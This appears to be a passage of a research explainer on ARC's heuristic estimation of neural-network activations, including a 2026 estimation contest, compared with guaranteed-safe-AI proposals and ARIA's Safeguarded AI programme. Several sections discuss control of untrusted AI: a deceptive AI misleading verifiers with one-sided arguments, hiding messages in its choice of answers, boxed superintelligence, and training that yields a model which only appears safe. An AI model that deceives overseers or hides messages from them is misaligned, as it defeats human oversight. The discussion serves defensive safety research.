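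The researchers also used the estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training changes the weights, because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to develop better estimation methods through the White-Box Estimation Challenge. According to AIcrowd, entrants write a program that takes a random ReLU network's weights and estimates the average value of each neuron in the final layer. They may use any method, including sampling. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, with any share below a set minimum counted as that minimum. Lower scores are better. A re-run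 on unseen networks decides the main prizes.

The warm-up round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1 quadrupled the depth to 32 layers, with a budget large enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers wrote that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

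Entrants' own measurements agree. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, ran ARC's code with second-order cumulants on 40 of the networks and found that its squared error was about 39 times that of his own sampling program. When he supplied the previous layer's true statistics, the error from one step was smaller than his sampling program's total error, but over 32 layers the errors compounded to about 52 times the one-step error.

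Some of these errors also cancelled one another. When Henry replaced the estimated covariances with the true ones at every layer, the final error rose by about two thirds. Christiano and colleagues had warned in 2022 that correct information can make a heuristic estimate worse, as it did here. Henry got better results by fitting corrections to the way errors built up over the whole network, but his sampling program still did better.

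The strongest sampling entries used carefully chosen inputs. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs and scored about four times better than plain random sampling. Choosing these inputs requires no randomness, but the method still generalises from them, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

Henry also surveyed other entrants' reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). The best improvement on cumulant propagation that he described cut the error of the third-order version by 77%, but still had about eight times the error of sampling with evenly spread inputs on the same networks. Henry noted in the first version of the survey that most high-scoring entrants had published nothing. He also noted that the organisers had removed the two top entries, whose errors no published technique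 could explain.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power K. The new dimensions lowered this ratio from 1/8 to 1/64, while the budget still covered about 65,000 runs.

The results then reversed in favor of heuristic estimates. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reported that pure sampling scored about 200 times worse than a program based on third-order cumulants, which stood around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. Even ARC's example program, which tracks only averages and covariances, scored about three times better than sampling. Adding third-order cumulants cut its squared error from 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a rough allowance for fourth-order cumulants halved the remaining error.

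ARC's published third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo had to compress it. The fourth-order correction used constants fitted to eight of the public networks, so the program's estimates were not derived solely from the network being analyzed. The leading entries had lower error and used less computation, and 504aldo did not know how they worked.

The Phase 2 figures are one entrant's measurements and interim leaderboard scores, not results from the final re-run, which could change the order of the entries but is unlikely to reverse a 200-fold gap. The two phases suggest that estimates based on a network's structure can beat sampling at a depth of 16 layers if the network is wide enough, and that ARC's published method fails when a network is deep relative to its width. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks and narrow ones as open problems.

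### From random networks to trained ones

All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so if ARC could start with a good estimate and keep it accurate after each small training step, it would have a good estimate for the trained network. ARC expects updating the estimate to be much harder than making the first one.

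Training undermines the method's main assumption, that the estimator can safely drop high-order cumulants. That works in a random network, where the low-order cumulants matter most. But training selects weights for what they do, and can make a few particular high-order relations important. An estimator would then need advice about which ones to track. A guarantee that averages over random weights also provides little assurance about trained weights, especially if the worry is that training has produced a model that only appears to behave well.

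ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network had one very wide hidden layer, and only the final set of weights was trained. In 2025, ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for this network. Its researchers had a way to record the structure they needed during training, but were still looking for an efficient way to turn it into an estimate.

In 2024, ARC tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from trained transformer language models with one to four layers (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*). ARC's method of extrapolating from the models' internal activations did better than naive sampling but worse than searching for inputs that trigger the rare output.

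A frontier model also gets its inputs from people, and no formula describes what they will type. Winer thinks developers can acceptably learn about those inputs from samples, because nobody has optimised the world's data to fool them, whereas training might optimise a model to do so. In his 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on this problem. He was more worried about identifying the structure that training adds, since ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example. He wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

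## How ARC's position compares with guaranteed safe AI proposals

Most advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about the plans, controllers or programs that an AI system produces, not about large neural networks, and they are willing to leave the system itself unexplained. ARC's objection to proofs about neural networks therefore applies to less of their work than the name suggests. The paper that defines guaranteed safe AI cites none of ARC's work on heuristic arguments, and ARC does not appear to have written about these proposals, so a comparison has to rely on what each side says about its own plans.

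### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

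One example from the guaranteed safe AI proposals is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Before the machine makes a sequence, an AI system has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

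In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on what the system has seen and done. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some things, such as what a person will decide to do, may have no known probability. The verifier then has to cover every distribution in the set. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it is in a permitted range.

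The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–5 | Increasingly thorough tests, up to automated attacks that use the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure that must be correct if the world model is |
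| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Probabilistic guarantees therefore count, and a proof that failure is impossible is a special case of level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, although their definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinite computation.

A heuristic estimate could not reach level 9, because the true failure rate may be higher than the estimate. But one of ARC's estimators might meet the definition's weaker standard if someone proved that it converges on the right answer as it uses more computation.

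Both sides also reason from independence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in n² uses. ARC would presume independence until someone gave a reason to doubt it. A level 9 verifier could use the n² figure only if someone had proved independence or written it into the world model, where others could challenge it.

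### What ARC's objection applies to

ARC's objection applies fully to proofs about a large trained network, and leading advocates of guaranteed safe AI largely accept it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in a talk that a model's weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) partly to answer him. Ammann largely agreed, and replied that the guarantees are not meant to be about large AI models. Steve Omohundro, another coauthor, conceded in a comment that existing methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers.

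Researchers can prove some narrow properties of fairly large networks. David Dalrymple (davidad) mentions a competition that produced proofs about VGG16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million weights. The proofs concerned adversarial robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given image changes the network's answer. Such a proof covers only images very similar to the original, whereas a proof that a language model never helps anyone build a weapon would have to cover everything a user might type.

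Dalrymple's own plan, the Open Agency Architecture, would keep a superintelligent system in a box and accept from it only arguments that "a much smaller policy network", combined with a model of the physical world, satisfies a specification people had already agreed on. The verifier would put an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the policy would stay in the box if that bound was too high.

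A made-up example shows why worst-case reasoning can work better here. Suppose a controller keeps a tank near a target temperature. Each minute it halves the current error, and then disturbances move the temperature by at most 1 degree. If the error is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most ½ × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, so it can never exceed 2 degrees. If the disturbances were random 1-degree pushes up or down, each independent of the others, the error would typically be about 1.2 degrees. The guaranteed maximum is therefore less than twice the typical error, whereas in the earlier example of a network with 10,000 stray interactions, the worst case was a hundred times the typical one.

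Even for the tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the proofs that took less compute gave loose bounds, so small size alone doesn't ensure a tight proof. But those researchers had to work with the networks that training produced, while Dalrymple's system could reject any policy it couldn't verify and look for another. It is still unclear whether small, verifiable policies can do enough useful work.

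In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan for a British research programme that Dalrymple set up, Ammann accepts that a direct proof may be out of reach even for a neural network that controls a power grid. The plan is to use neural certificates instead, which are learned mathematical objects that imply a property and are much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the number always falls, the system must settle down, so there is no need to trace every path it could take.

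*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes removing the neural network from the finished product in most cases. A network would learn a task, and AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary software, either by writing the program directly or by studying the network's internals. The software would carry a machine-checkable proof that it met its specification. Under a global industry standard, powerful hardware would run only software with such a proof, and the hardware would have its own proofs, including proofs that it could detect tampering.

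Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better than ordinary software at learning an algorithm but not at running it. Training uses the effects of small changes to a network's weights to improve it, while a search through possible programs has no such guidance. Once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as well.

ARC's objection to formal proofs about neural networks doesn't apply to proofs about software extracted from a network and designed to be easy to verify. The proof only has to show that the software meets its safety specification, not that it matches the original network. If the extraction is poor, the software will perform badly, but the proof will still hold.

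Proof becomes difficult again if a network's abilities depend on the messy details that extraction leaves out. ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be about as large as the network, and software that preserved all that detail might be no easier to prove things about than the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on the fast progress of interpretability research in 2023, and acknowledged that language models themselves look "far too messy" for easy verification.

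Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that proof is the only path to safety. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This reasoning holds only if proofs can be any length, and the shortest proof that a language model is safe might be far too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the model has a flaw an attacker could exploit.

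### When an untrusted AI supplies the argument

The strongest reason to prefer proof is that the system making the argument may be trying to deceive people. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, has about 300 lines of code, so people can inspect it. If the checker accepts a proof, people can trust the proof whatever the AI's motives. ARC has no equivalent safeguard yet, because a one-sided selection of true arguments can mislead a heuristic estimator.

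An AI could still hide a message in its choice among several valid answers. Ammann's 2025 essay suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A looser rule would limit the number of valid answers. For example, a choice among 1,024 answers can carry ten bits.

These protections don't cover the world model or the specification. An AI that writes either one could leave out a danger, and a valid proof would not reveal the omission. Ammann therefore wants AI to help draft world models and human experts to be able to audit them. The 2026 plan treats this as a central design problem, because as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

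### What people still have to supply

Each approach depends on something that its own mathematics can't provide.

| Approach | What it would establish facts about | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's original plan | A small controller | A model of the physical world and a safety specification |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Software and the hardware that runs it | Specifications, and models of the hardware and of possible attackers |
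| ARC | A large trained network | A realistic distribution of inputs and a definition of catastrophe |

Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann's 2025 essay quotes at length, argues that any guarantee will be about a "severely simplified" model, not the world itself. He points to the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but this proved nothing about whether it would land safely. Dickson thinks it would be more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, but that advocates mostly promise failure rates of zero.

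Ammann replies that the proposal does not guarantee perfect safety, and that a model can be vague without being wrong. A model that sets only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature is correct as long as the temperature stays below 50, and a proof can use that limit without the exact temperature. A monitor can also detect readings that contradict the model and switch to a simpler backup controller.

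This answers the complaint that a model would have to be exact, but not the worry that it might omit something important. In the tank example, a single 3-degree disturbance could push the error past 2 degrees without making the proof invalid. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per minute and ε equal to one in 10,000, that guarantee falls to about 36% after a week. If ε is one in a million, it is about 99%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which has to be estimated from experience because it describes how well the model fits the world.

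The DNA example shows that the difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the choice of model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that the model only has to rule out infection, so it could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only viruses, whereas the specification in the 2024 paper also mentions toxic chemicals. Omohundro would avoid the prediction by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and proving only that the machine cannot make any others. This proof is much easier, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

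In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds makes the broader complaint that advocates talk about well-understood, closed settings when explaining why the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of AI in general when explaining why it matters. He calls the agenda "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration. He also argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system as it runs. That goes too far, since the guarantee depends on a model and monitoring checks whether the model still fits, but it is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed".

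The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann says the approach suits power grids and supply chains but is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only formally verifiable tasks. Omohundro answers that an AI that accepts formal problem statements and returns proven solutions can solve any problem people want solved. But people would first have to state the problem formally, which Ammann considers intractable for chatbots.

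ARC's approach is more ambitious here because it aims to analyse language models themselves. It studies how inputs lead to outputs, which avoids the need to model the physical world. However, whether an output is catastrophic often depends on what happens next. The same code might be a harmless exercise or part of an attack on a power grid. To estimate how often a model produces catastrophic outputs, ARC needs a test that distinguishes such cases.

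The 2024 paper includes a possible starting point for defining harm. Under this definition, roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default for the situation and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this would be difficult to apply in a complex world model. ARC would face much the same difficulty in defining catastrophe.

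ARC also needs to know which inputs a model will receive. An estimate that a model fails on one in a trillion typical prompts is little help against an attacker who is searching for those failures, since a single successful prompt can be reused. A proof that covers every input would rule out such prompts. ARC would need to include the attacker's behaviour in its distribution of inputs, which is much harder than collecting samples of ordinary use.

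### From guaranteed AI to verified software

Dalrymple's ideas became a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme launched in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposals.

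ARIA soon changed its plan in response to AI progress. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA had based the original plan on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

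Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents write software and prove it correct. It will end in late 2027.

Software is a natural place to start because programs are formal objects, and engineers can write them with proof in mind. HACMS, an earlier American military programme, showed that this can work. Its verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system.

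AI could reduce that effort. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The test measured programming, not proof, but the large machine-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that AI can increasingly do both. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and others to attack them. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control when they communicate over the internet.

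Verified software would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, but would not show whether a particular model is hostile. One commenter on Ammann's 2025 essay said better software security would be welcome but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Others replied that better security could help stop governments from stealing powerful models and help developers contain untrusted ones.

Dalrymple is now a technical adviser to the programme, and his views have changed more than the programme has. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called his former self "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". According to the episode's description, he no longer thinks global coordination around safe AI use is plausible. He now puts more hope in well-aligned AI systems that recognise shared notions of good and cooperate to defend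 against harmful ones. The episode's title gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 5%.

He still considers verified software and the tools for producing proofs essential. He had said that his original plan was only about 30% likely to work in time. He attributes his change of course to politics and the character of recent AI systems, so it is not evidence for ARC's claim that useful proofs about large networks would be too long.
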